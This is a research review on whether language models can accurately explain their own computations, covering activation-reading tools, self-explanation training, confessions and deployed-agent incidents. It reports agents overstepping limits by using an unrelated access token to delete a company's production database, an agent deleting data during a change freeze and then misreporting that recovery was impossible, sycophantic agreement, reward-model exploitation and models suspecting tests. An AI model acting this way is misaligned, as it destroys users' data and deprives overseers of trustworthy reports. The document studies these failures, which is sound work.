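Singh and colleagues also re-examined two experiments in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues ran sentences about everyday behaviour through a model and sorted them into two groups according to the activations they produced. They then showed the model some of the sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which looked like evidence that it had access to the activations behind the labels.

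But the model could have worked out the labels from the sentences alone. Some of the groups, for example, roughly separated decent acts from wrong ones, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the network's layers process them. For groups based on the main pattern of variation in the activations, these classifiers did at least as well as the model. For the groups based on right and wrong, the researchers shuffled the moral labels before working out how to sort the activations, so that the groups no longer matched any meaning in the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level expected from always picking the larger group.

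The other experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave models false information that contradicted what they had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to choose one of three levels to predict how strongly their activations favoured each answer. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time about the true answer and 42% about the false one. A classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 57% and 50% of the time, respectively. The models' success in these two experiments is therefore no evidence of inside knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test.

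A narrower version of Lindsey's central result still holds. An injection doesn't change the text, so a model that reports injections more often when one has occurred must be using information from its activations. Singh and colleagues accept this but object that a very simple mechanism could produce the same reports. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number became unusually large, and be right most of the time, without representing anything about its own thinking. They don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

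Even the original result would give only limited reason to trust post-hoc explanations. Detecting an unusual disturbance after a researcher has asked about one is a different task from identifying which detail in a patient's profile led to an answer. In the addition case, the model could draw on many of the activations from its calculation when it explained itself, but it still described the schoolbook method.

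### Natural language autoencoders

If a model can't reliably describe its own activations, another model might do it better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool for this built from two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a short description of them. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to recreate the activations. If the result is close to the original activations, the description must have contained much of their information.

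The researchers score the reconstruction by comparing its error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is only as accurate as guessing the average scores 0. Their trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

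The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the verbalizer initially can't read activations and writes nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to turn the guesses back into activations. This brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it further by rewarding descriptions that allowed a better reconstruction.

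In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that it had chosen "rabbit" before starting the second line. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activations, and applied that change to Claude. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the output.

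The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals. For the tool trained on Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that named particular people, places or works and 24% of claims about other details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes.

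Those percentages cover claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested are much harder to check and may be no more accurate. The verbalizer is a language model that learned to write plausible descriptions, so its output can be wrong in some of the same ways as a self-explanation. The verbalizer could also infer something from the activations that the original model did not.

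### The Carthage test

Because the training begins with Claude's guesses, the finished verbalizer might repeat whatever the guesses contained. Other researchers tested this on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, by adding the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. After the first stage of training, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence, although it presumably had nothing to do with Qwen's internal computation.

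Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of that stage, probably because descriptions had a length limit and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about the activations. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

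The method worked much less well on false statements that varied with the text. The researchers asked Claude to make every guess false but related to the passage, and trained another autoencoder on the results. Only 0.7% of this autoencoder's claims were true, but its reconstruction score was 0.68, almost the same as the normally trained version's 0.70. The normal version's share of true claims also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%, while its reconstruction score rose.

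A high reconstruction score is poor evidence that a description is true. False statements may still follow the topic closely enough for the reconstructor to learn what they stand for. Most descriptions also quoted the last word of the text correctly, which alone helps the reconstruction a great deal. The tool for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more true claims than these small ones, despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. The small tools' error rates may therefore not carry over to larger models.

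### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a user's questions about another model's activations, such as which language the text is in or whether the model represents the conversation as a possible test. To train an oracle, developers use conversations where they already know the answer, often because an earlier instruction determined how the model would behave.

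Oracles are convenient because users can ask them specific questions, but a question can also prompt a false explanation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why an assistant had answered in a certain way about bypassing electronic locks, it gave an irrelevant explanation about making a brand name memorable. They also found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. A natural language autoencoder receives no question, so if its descriptions mention Russian before anyone has raised the subject, that is better evidence than an oracle answering yes to "Does the model think the user is Russian?".

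### Whether the tools help predict a model's behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools help explain behaviour found in ordinary use. They had already measured how thousands of prompt edits changed such behaviour, as in the case of the misread randomNum function. They gave another model, the predictor, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points.

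The predictor sometimes had only the conversation and sometimes could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a short list of labelled features similar to those in the addition graph.

The table gives the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma-3-27B's prompts. The score is the chance that the predictor ranked a randomly chosen edit that mattered above a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

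| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the model under study. Varying the number of consultations didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool.

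The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma was distinguishing between models that can and can't generate text, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the chance that the reminder would matter from 50% to 25%.

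In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a live-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly lowered its estimate of the probability that the default mattered from 56% to 32%. The descriptions had suggested a plausible but wrong reason for the output, as a self-explanation can.

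Gains and losses like these roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder mostly made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% for edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% for edits that had one.

The tools often described both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two, as a causal explanation must. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly gave the edited detail as the cause in only three. A doctor can't tell from a description that mentions chest pain and heart disease whether the chest pain led to the diagnosis.

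### Guessing the published discoveries

A tool that can't show which explanation is right might still suggest explanations that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four case studies from the paper on natural language autoencoders. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each. Both models finished training before the paper appeared. The table shows how often the published cause was among the first three guesses.

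| Behaviour | Cause found with the autoencoder | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in Russian to an English prompt | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reporting the right answer when a calculation tool returned a wrong one | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model chose the rhyme before starting the line | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
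| Repeating a wrong answer after correct working | The model had memorised the wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The models could usually guess the cause without seeing any activations, but their first guess was less reliable. Opus 4.1 ranked the rhyme explanation first in only two of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 ranked the faulty training data first in only three.

The test may make the discoveries look easier than they were. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which could have affected the details they included. The finding about rhymes had also appeared in the 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, so the models might have learned it there. And when one of three guesses is correct, someone still has to find out which. Karvonen and colleagues draw the same lesson and argue that the tools need to get better at distinguishing competing explanations. They still consider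 the tools useful for scanning large numbers of conversations for anything unusual.

### Limits of the null result

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose outcome was being predicted. Their result therefore doesn't apply to methods like the one in the *Polymer* example, where researchers replaced a feature and watched the answer change. They also don't know how high a score is possible, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, or the information may be there and future tools may extract it better.

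Similar tools have succeeded at a different task, finding a motive that was trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. AI agents with access to a natural language autoencoder could find the motive without seeing the training data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted habit like this is easier to find because it shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. In ordinary use, the cause is usually a detail of the prompt, and the activations reflect such details whether or not they affected the answer.

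Their test is also limited as a way to judge the tools, because it covers only behaviour whose causes researchers can establish with prompt edits, and anyone who can make those edits has little need for the tools. The tools would be most valuable for questions that edits can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 tokens from each response and checked whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. They found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test questions. On seven of those 10 sets, the model never mentioned a test in its text. The rate tended to fall when they made the questions more realistic, which is what we would expect if the descriptions were detecting real suspicion. But researchers can't tell from the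 rate how often the model actually suspected a test, or whether the suspicion changed what it did. Karvonen and colleagues see their null result mainly as a warning about cases like this, where researchers have no experiment to show when a tool is wrong.

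## Training models to explain themselves more accurately

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for accurately describing what drives its outputs. Researchers have tried to change this by measuring what alters a model's output and then training the model to report what they found.

### Measuring a cause and training on it

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with hints in four steps:

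1. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question followed by a hint such as "The answer is B", and recorded its answer.
2. They removed the hint and recorded the answer again.
3. They turned the comparison into a correct statement, either that the answer would change to a particular letter without the hint or that it would stay the same.
4. They trained the model to give this statement when they showed it the question with the hint and asked what would happen without it.

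After training on about 12,600 examples, the model's predictions were right on 83.4% of new questions, up from 8.9%. A prediction counted as right only if it correctly stated both the answer's letter and whether the answer would change. Before training, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although removing the hint changed its answer on two-thirds of the test questions.

These labels come from running the model, so training doesn't reward explanations that are plausible but false. But someone has to choose what to measure. The question also names the possible cause, which makes the model's task easier than explaining itself from scratch.

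### A second model as a control

A model could do well on this test by learning general facts from the training examples, such as that it tends to follow hints on hard questions. Another model could learn them from the same examples. Researchers therefore train a second model on the same data about the first to look for privileged access, which is information about a model's own workings that an outside observer cannot use. If the first model still predicts itself better than the second model does, their shared training data can't explain the difference.

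*Looking Inward* introduced this control with questions about short, hypothetical outputs. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should report that the second character of its response would be "u". The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

After training on about 30,000 examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behavior 48.5% of the time on kinds of prompt it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama, correctly predicted Llama's behavior 31.8% of the time. When the models swapped roles, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so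 more data didn't close the gap.

The paper suggests that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would output and then reading off the second character. This would explain why training failed on longer outputs. Predicting the length of a response or the name of a story's main character would require simulating many tokens at once, and on these tasks the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

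Li and colleagues applied the control to hints and to two tasks about a network's internals. Models described which inputs activate a given feature, and predicted what would happen when researchers copied activations from one prompt into another. For example, copying activations from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" might change the answer from France to Italy. In the table, a language model rated the feature descriptions out of 100, and the other scores are percentages of exactly correct predictions.

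| Task | Model explained | Trained on itself | Other model, same data | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Copied activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Copied activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

The advantage ranges from 6 to 25 points. The wording of the hint may partly explain the largest gap, since Llama's hint gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question" while Qwen's gave the answer to the question itself.

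*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* cautions that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in training data or design. Results on the feature task support this. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did (77.0 against 76.2). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1. In general, the more closely two models' activations matched, the better one could describe the other's features. A closely related model therefore seems to have much the same access to a model's features as the model itself has.

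### Tests that found no advantage

*Looking Inward* also reports two tasks in which models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The first relied on the fact that models often abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama learned to predict whether it would do so with 74.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but GPT-4o, trained on the same data, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. The second task was to predict whether a user's stated opinion would sway the model.

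Later papers summarise these findings in opposite ways. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, cite the work as evidence that trained models have privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding no such access when the question is about hints. Both summaries are correct because they refer to different experiments in the same paper.

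Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage over an outsider in judging their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Earlier researchers had treated it as a simple form of introspection when a model wrote a sentence and correctly judged from that sentence whether its temperature was high. Song and colleagues compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer used on them while they slept, and reports a fever. They propose counting a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than what an outsider could learn using no more computation.

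Researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then to say whether their temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always said high when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when it asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Their judgements were no better than chance, and no better than those of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

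Reporting its temperature setting is a hard test of a model's self-knowledge, because temperature acts after the network has computed its probabilities. The network isn't told the setting, and the only trace it could use is that some of the chosen words were ones it had given low probability. Failing this test is weak evidence about whether a model can report influences that the network does process, such as a patient's chest pain.

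### Why the results differ

The temperature study used models without further training, while the positive results came after training on thousands of examples. Training can't fully explain the difference, though, because Karvonen and colleagues trained models and still found no privileged access. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same pair as Li and colleagues, and trained each model on 23,944 examples of how prompt edits had affected one of the two. Neither model predicted the effects on itself better than the other model did after training on the same examples.

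The tasks differ in how easily a model can find the answer by simulating itself. To predict how it would answer a multiple-choice question without the hint, Qwen can ignore the hint and answer the question, using the same weights that would produce the real answer. Llama has to predict which mistakes Qwen would make. A model has no similar shortcut for predicting whether renaming two inputs would change how often it misreads a piece of code. This explanation fits most of the results, but none of these studies tested it directly.

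Karvonen and colleagues say they are uncertain about the cause. They suggest, among other possibilities, that on a broad set of behaviours both models must first learn how the target usually behaves, and that privileged access would help only after much more training. Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their feature task, where the model's advantage in describing itself was largest when training data was scarce.

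Even a positive result from this control is weak evidence that a model can look back at how it reached an earlier answer, because a model that simulates itself computes an answer from scratch.

### Explaining a model that keeps changing

Training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, so labels researchers measured beforehand may be out of date by the end. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied whether the trained model describes its old or current behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on labels from its original version and added a penalty for drifting from that version's answers. The penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it.

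When the original and current behaviour required different explanations, the trained model described its current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories on Reddit, and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted its old behaviour better.

The method tolerated some errors in the labels. In the test with hints, it still worked when 30% of the labels were deliberately wrong, but it failed at 40%. In another test, the researchers replaced all of Qwen's labels with Llama's, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. The trained Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

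The researchers also trained the model to answer nonsense questions, without giving it labels for how hints affected those answers. It then explained the hints' effects on these answers with 90.5% accuracy. Self-simulation could also produce this result. If the training teaches a model to answer while ignoring the hint, its predictions will follow its current behaviour because it makes them with its current weights. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues altered activations in ways that shifted the model's answer, its explanation usually shifted in the same direction.

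Developers may therefore not need to keep replacing labels as a model changes. But each model learned to report on one kind of cue, and the researchers leave open whether broader training would work as well.

### Large gains on cues and small gains elsewhere

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains models to write better reasoning rather than to answer questions about a named edit. A second language model, the simulator, reads the first model's chain of thought and predicts how that model would answer a changed question. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator can predict the answer, and then trains on the rewritten version. The results concern chains of thought, but the reward used in training would also suit post-hoc explanations.

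The method discourages the model from hiding its reliance on a cue, but not from relying on it. In one example, a user describes eating the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and says she thinks it was no big deal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her before and after training, but after training its reasoning included an argument that she was in the wrong, followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

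In tests with planted cues, the training raised the simulator's score by about 35 points. The score combines how often the simulator detected cues that had changed the answer with how often it avoided false alarms, so a model can't get a high score by attributing every answer to the cue. On one set of questions, the simulator went from detecting 12% of influential cues to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking for faithful reasoning, or describing the test in the prompt, helped much less.

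For ordinary changes to benchmark questions, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, this gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. The 35 for planted cues and the 2 for ordinary changes aren't on the same scale, and Hase and Potts chose ordinary changes where the model's answer would be hard for the simulator to predict. Still, the difference is large enough that success with planted cues is a poor guide to success in general.

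The method also brought little improvement on cues that argue against an option, such as a comment that marks an answer as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score on such cues rose from 53% to 57%, while the score on cues that favour an option rose from 34% to 72%. A model can therefore learn to report that it followed a suggestion without learning to report that a warning steered it away from an answer.

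### Predicting edits and writing explanations

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of causes, using the prompt-edit experiments from their study of behaviour in ordinary use. After one of its own responses, the model had to answer a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

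Both models improved on new behaviours, including some from a different source of conversations. They also improved on tests with planted hints, which the training data had not targeted. In these tests, the model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer.

| Model | Kind of hint | Said yes when the hint had mattered, before and after training | Said yes when it had not, before and after training |
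|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 100%, 82% | 100%, 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cue in a multiple-choice question | 99%, 83% | 99%, 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 0%, 11% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Cue in a multiple-choice question | 19%, 45% | 1%, 1% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always reported that the hint had influenced its answer, while the larger model rarely did. Training made the smaller model's reports informative, especially about opinions. The larger model still failed to report 89% of the opinions that had influenced its answers, so a user could trust it when it reported an influence but not when it denied one.

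On new behaviours, the trained models ranked edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the task and only read the conversation. They did slightly better than Claude on a larger, unfiltered set of edits, mostly where the reason for the behaviour was vague. Someone who can use a strong outside model would therefore gain little from asking the trained model about itself.

In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to write explanations in their own words. Each training example was a report listing the causes of a behaviour, the edits that supported each cause and the explanations that the experiments had ruled out. Such an explanation would be more useful to a user than a yes or no, because it could name a cause that nobody had suggested.

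When the larger model was asked why it had given an answer that agreed with a hint, its explanation correctly identified whether the hint had affected the answer 68% of the time, up from 59%. The smaller model learned to cite the hint whether or not it had affected the answer. It cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of cases where it hadn't.

The researchers also gave the explanations to five other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate than with the conversation alone. Strong readers could already predict many effects, and the explanations misled them with specific, confident, but often false claims about edits. The training reports described real experiments, so a model that imitates them sounds as if it has tested its claims when it has not.

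These findings look worse than the gains Mayne and colleagues measured without any such training. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, because Mayne and colleagues mostly used classifications of short records, while this study used questions about mistakes and odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

### Confessions

A developer can also train a model to report what it did wrong, without having to measure what caused its output. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) train GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession when asked for one after it answers. The confession is a separate report on whether the answer followed the model's instructions and policies. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and its score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a coding task isn't penalized for admitting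 it.

The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke failures such as invented facts, broken instructions and cheating. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, not just those where it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its failures. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so much of the result reflects what the model would have admitted without training if asked.

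A confession can't include a failure that the model doesn't recognise. If the model gives a wrong date because it has learned the wrong date, an honest confession will repeat the mistake. Admitting a broken rule also doesn't explain why the model broke it. In the nurse example, a model could truthfully confirm that it had followed every instruction while the candidate's gender still affected its choice. Training could correct this only if whoever scores the confession knew about the effect of gender.

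### Causes outside the training data

Training has clearly improved models' answers when someone names a possible cause and asks whether it mattered. The improvement has carried over to new questions, new kinds of hint and new sources of conversations. Plunkett and colleagues also found that training models to report some of their preferences improved their reports of other preferences. But *Looking Inward* found that training did little to improve other forms of self-knowledge. GPT-4o's score rose from 26% to 41% on a test that closely resembled its training, but did not improve consistently on the other tests in the same set.

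The evidence is weaker for causes the model has to find for itself. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours with a single clear trigger, such as one phrase in the prompt, and found that trained models mentioned the trigger more often in their explanations. They treat this result as preliminary because the same process produced both the training data and the test.

Every test of transfer in these studies also used causes that researchers could measure independently. A developer can leave one class of measurable cause out of training and check whether the model still reports it, as Karvonen and colleagues did with hints. This check isn't possible for a cause that no experiment can isolate, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

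## Explanations given by deployed systems after a failure

When a system fails in ordinary use, nobody has planted the cause or measured it in advance. Investigators usually have automatic logs of commands and other events, plus whatever the system writes when asked what happened. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, people asked the system to explain the failure, and some treated its answer as evidence.

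### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental firms. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model. An agent can take actions, such as running commands, as well as write text. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described what happened on 24 April in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. In nine seconds, the command deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database and, according to Crane, the backups too.

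Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the command and the token, and adds that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent also used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the 48-hour delay applied to deletions made from the dashboard.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it quoted a rule, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and added, "that's exactly what I did." It then listed other failings and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". The table groups the agent's main claims by the kind of evidence needed to check them.

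| Claim in the agent's reply | Evidence that could check it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crane never asked it to delete anything | The conversation | Crane agrees |
| Its rules banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them | The instructions in its context | Crane says this fits Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules |
| It didn't check whether staging and production shared the volume | The log of its earlier commands | None, because Crane's post gives only the deletion command |
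| It didn't read Railway's documentation first | The log of files and pages it opened | None |
| It was trying to "fix" the credential mismatch | A log can show that the mismatch came first, but not the purpose of the deletion | None |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | No log | None |
| "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it" | No log | None |

The agent's claims about its reasons may be true, but the log would contain the same commands if the agent had never distinguished staging from production, or if it had noticed a risk to production and gone ahead anyway. Replaying the session with a warning that the volume held live data could help separate these possibilities. Anything the agent wrote before the command would also be useful evidence, though Crane's post doesn't quote any.

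The agent could have produced "I guessed" by rereading the conversation, since a deletion with no check before it looks like a guess to anyone. Abdelwahab, who had no access to the model's activations, gave a similar explanation. He wrote that agents often misunderstand the difference between production and staging, and that this one had treated deletion as a reasonable step. By Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test, the agent's reply is therefore no evidence of inside knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because Abdelwahab was responding to Crane's post and had probably read the agent's explanation in it.

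### How the question and the rules could have shaped the reply

Crane's post only paraphrases his question, but the agent had a set of rules in its context and was answering someone whose data it had just destroyed. The first rule forbids guessing, and the first reason in the reply is that the agent guessed. A model can produce a convincing confession by admitting to breaking each of its rules in turn, much as an employee might to an angry manager. Different rules might have produced a different confession about the same deletion.

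In one of the admissions, the agent also stretched the rule it cited. The rule is about commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. The agent argued that the rule applied anyway because the deletion was "far worse than a force push", one of the git commands the rule names. This is a reasonable argument about what the rule should cover, but it isn't a report of what happened.

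The reply doesn't mention the token. Crane and Railway both treat the token as central, because without it the agent could not have deleted the volume. An investigator who worked only from the confession would have missed the token and the lack of a delay on deletions. Railway has since added that delay.

Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asked how anyone could expect the chatbot to apportion fault accurately. Crane also blamed Cursor and Railway, but described the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing." *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) likewise presented the reply as an admission.

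Some models accept blame when they have done nothing wrong. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 365 tasks in which the agent's work was correct but was later blamed for a problem. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a correctly configured security certificate for a connection error. The agents had evidence supporting their work but couldn't access the facts that would have disproved the accusation.

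The share of runs in which a model at least partly accepted the blame ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 68.7% for the small model Qwen-3.5-9B. It was 8.7% for Claude Opus 5, and the study didn't include Opus 4.6. The coding tool also made a difference, with GPT-5.6-Sol accepting blame in 41% of runs in one tool and 55% in another. When the researchers added a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed any verified work, the rate for two models combined fell from 39% to 17%.

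These rates are evidence that an accusation alone can produce an admission, and that instructions can make such admissions more or less common. They do not estimate the chance that the PocketOS agent's confession was false, because that agent did delete the database.

Models also differ in how readily they confess to general habits. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how models answered 40 questions about each of four traits, such as inventing citations, that developers had not trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to each trait in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. Some of these confessions may have been accurate, since a model can invent citations without being trained to.

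### Replit

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. Fortune reported that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this unacceptable.

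The agent admitted to running commands without permission and, according to Tom's Hardware, explained that it had "panicked instead of thinking." Fortune reported that the supposed panic was a response to empty queries, which are database requests that return no data. An investigator could use a log to confirm that the queries came back empty just before the deletion, but not that anything like panic connected the two events.

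The agent also wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a *Fast Company* article quoted in a university blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Unless the contact data had taken much longer to collect, the agent exaggerated the loss.

The agent's most consequential error was about whether the data could be recovered. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then reported that "the rollback did work." Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data and *Fast Company* credits Replit, but both accounts contradict the agent. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

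This was a claim about Replit's product, not the agent's reasons, so Lemkin could check it by trying the rollback. The agent may not have known how rollbacks worked. Analytics India Magazine lists mandatory access to internal documentation for agents among the changes Masad announced, which suggests that this agent could answer such questions without consulting the documentation.

The questioning may also have encouraged a dramatic answer. Lemkin asked the agent to rate its own behaviour, and it gave the disaster 95 out of 100. Sean Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* points out that Lemkin also asked it to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. Such requests imply that the agent has done something terrible, so it may exaggerate the damage in response. Nobody reported asking the same agent a neutral question for comparison.

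Analytics India Magazine also reported that the AI's "own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion". The deletion was reversible, whatever text the magazine meant by "logs". An agent can write a summary that looks like a log, with times and numbered events, but it's still text from a language model. A log is better evidence only if other software recorded the events as they happened.

Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would not have relied on the agent when it reported deleting the database. He said he would have challenged it and found that it was wrong.

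### Grok

The coding agents were at least explaining their own actions, and the relevant commands could have been in their context. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X. X suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025, for less than half an hour according to users. When the account returned, people asked Grok to explain the suspension, which was X's action and not its own.

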